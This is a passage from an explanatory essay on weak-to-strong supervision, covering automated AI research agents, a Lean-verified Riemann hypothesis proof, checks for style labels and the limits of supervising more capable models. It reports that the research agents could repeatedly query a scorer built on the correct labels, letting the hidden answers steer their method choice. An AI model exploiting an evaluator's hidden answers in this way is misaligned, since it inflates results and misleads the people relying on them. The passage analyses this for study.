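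A recent attempt to close the gap looks much more successful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better training methods. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chatbot preferences, recovering 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against those labels. Correct answers therefore guided the choice of method, even though the student trained without them. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

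### Checks that need no annotator

The agents' scoring program needed a list of correct answers. In some fields, though, a program can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand, and developers can train models on the results of those checks instead of on human ratings.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. No annotator could have written a model answer, because nobody had a proof. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann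 Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists four computer checks that found no errors, but the 265-page guide it lists for human readers is still unfinished.

Even here, people had to define what counted as success. Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

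The post also discusses 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The human contribution resembled a labelling specification with a single entry, which people could check very carefully.

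### What could check a style

A musical genre, a dialect or a prose style has no equivalent of Lean, but some of its features can be checked against something other than an annotator's opinion:

| | Physical measurement | Authenticated originals | Recognised practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical genre | Metre, tempo, tuning | Dated scores and recordings | Musicians who play it |
| Dialect | Whether speakers pronounce the "r" in "car" | Recordings of people from the area | People who grew up speaking it |
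| Prose style | Sentence length, word frequency | Texts of known author and date | Editors and writers who work in it |

None of the experiments above used such checks to train a generator to produce a style, so the checks' value for this purpose is open to argument.

Measurement works best when it covers most of what a word means. A generator trained on clips from a simulator could learn the camera term "dolly" correctly even if every annotator misunderstood it. For a genre, measurement usually covers only part of the meaning. A program can reject a piece in four-four time as a waltz, but it can't accept every piece in three-four time, because minuets use it too. Similarly, a text generator rewarded for long sentences will write them, but long sentences alone aren't enough to make it sound like Henry James.

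Original texts can contain features that nobody has listed. Shakespeare's plays show which verbs take "-eth", whatever annotators believe, so a developer could train a model on the plays and use it to judge new passages. The blog experiment also relied on evidence independent of the annotators. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could show that the annotators were wrong.

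Using originals has two problems. A program that compares new passages with Shakespeare may give high scores to passages that mention kings and ghosts or copy his lines, rather than to those that match his style. Someone also has to decide which works belong in the collection. Scholars can often use documents to establish who wrote a play and when, but whether a piece belongs to a genre may depend on a critic's judgement. The collection is still useful, because scholars can examine a few hundred works far more thoroughly than annotators can examine millions of clips.

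Practitioners' judgements matter most for a style that is still in use. If people from Glasgow all agree that nobody there would say a certain sentence, it is hard to argue that the sentence is good Glaswegian. Their judgements are labels too, so the model is still limited by its labels, but those labels now come from speakers of the dialect instead of whoever a supplier happened to hire. A model might make fewer slips than any one speaker, but if it contradicts how speakers actually talk, it is wrong about the dialect. People sometimes deny using forms that recordings show them using, so a team should collect recordings as well as judgements.

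Some labels can't be checked against anything except the labeller's own judgement. If a developer wants pictures that a particular art director finds moody, the director's choices define the property. A model may predict those choices better than a colleague could, and it may even out inconsistencies from days when the director was tired. But it can't show that the director's overall sense of moodiness is wrong. The same is true of the reader who likes poems about the sun.

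The limit that labels place on a model is strongest for matters of taste, where people's judgements are the only standard. For living dialects and genres, a model can exceed its annotators but not the community whose usage gives the words their meaning. There is no permanent limit for properties that can be checked by measurement or against documents. In practice, a model may still fail to exceed its labels if the annotators share a predictable mistake, the model has no better concept of its own, and nobody uses the available check, as could easily happen with the label "dolly shot".

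### Supervising a more able model

People who supervise models more able than themselves are in the position of the weak teacher, but Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about how well such supervision will work. Future models will have trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating a small model. Its pre-training text also contained human answers to many of the test tasks, whereas abilities that no person has may be harder to bring out.

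A separate experiment partly addresses the second concern. The researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a more capable vision model that had been pre-trained without classification labels. The more capable model still recovered about half of the gap. But AlexNet's mistakes may be quite unlike those that people share.

Ordinary tests can hide the fact that a model has learned its supervisors' mistakes. Suppose supervisors answer 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and they label both the training examples and the test. A model that copies them perfectly scores 100 per cent, while a model that always gives the right answer scores 60. The developer would choose the copy. Adding more supervisors who make the same mistakes wouldn't change the result.

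A small number of answers from a better source could correct mistakes that the supervisors share. Li and Cai show that, for their simple models, choosing how much to trust each of m supervisors leaves at most m − 1 unknown quantities to estimate, or four for five groups of annotators, however complex the student model is. An expert's careful answers to questions on which the supervisors probably share a mistake may therefore help a developer more than thousands of extra votes.

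Wrong labels also don't necessarily destroy what a model has learned. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. The classifier was right 78 per cent of the time. The same kind of classifier scored 72 per cent on models without that fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned entirely on correct labels scored 82 per cent.

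All of this requires some correct answers. For a mathematical proof, people can check the statement and let Lean check the proof. For a question such as whether a long plan is wise, there may be no program that can check the answer and no expert who knows it. If the model then disagrees with its supervisors, they can't tell from the disagreement alone whether it has surpassed them or made a mistake.
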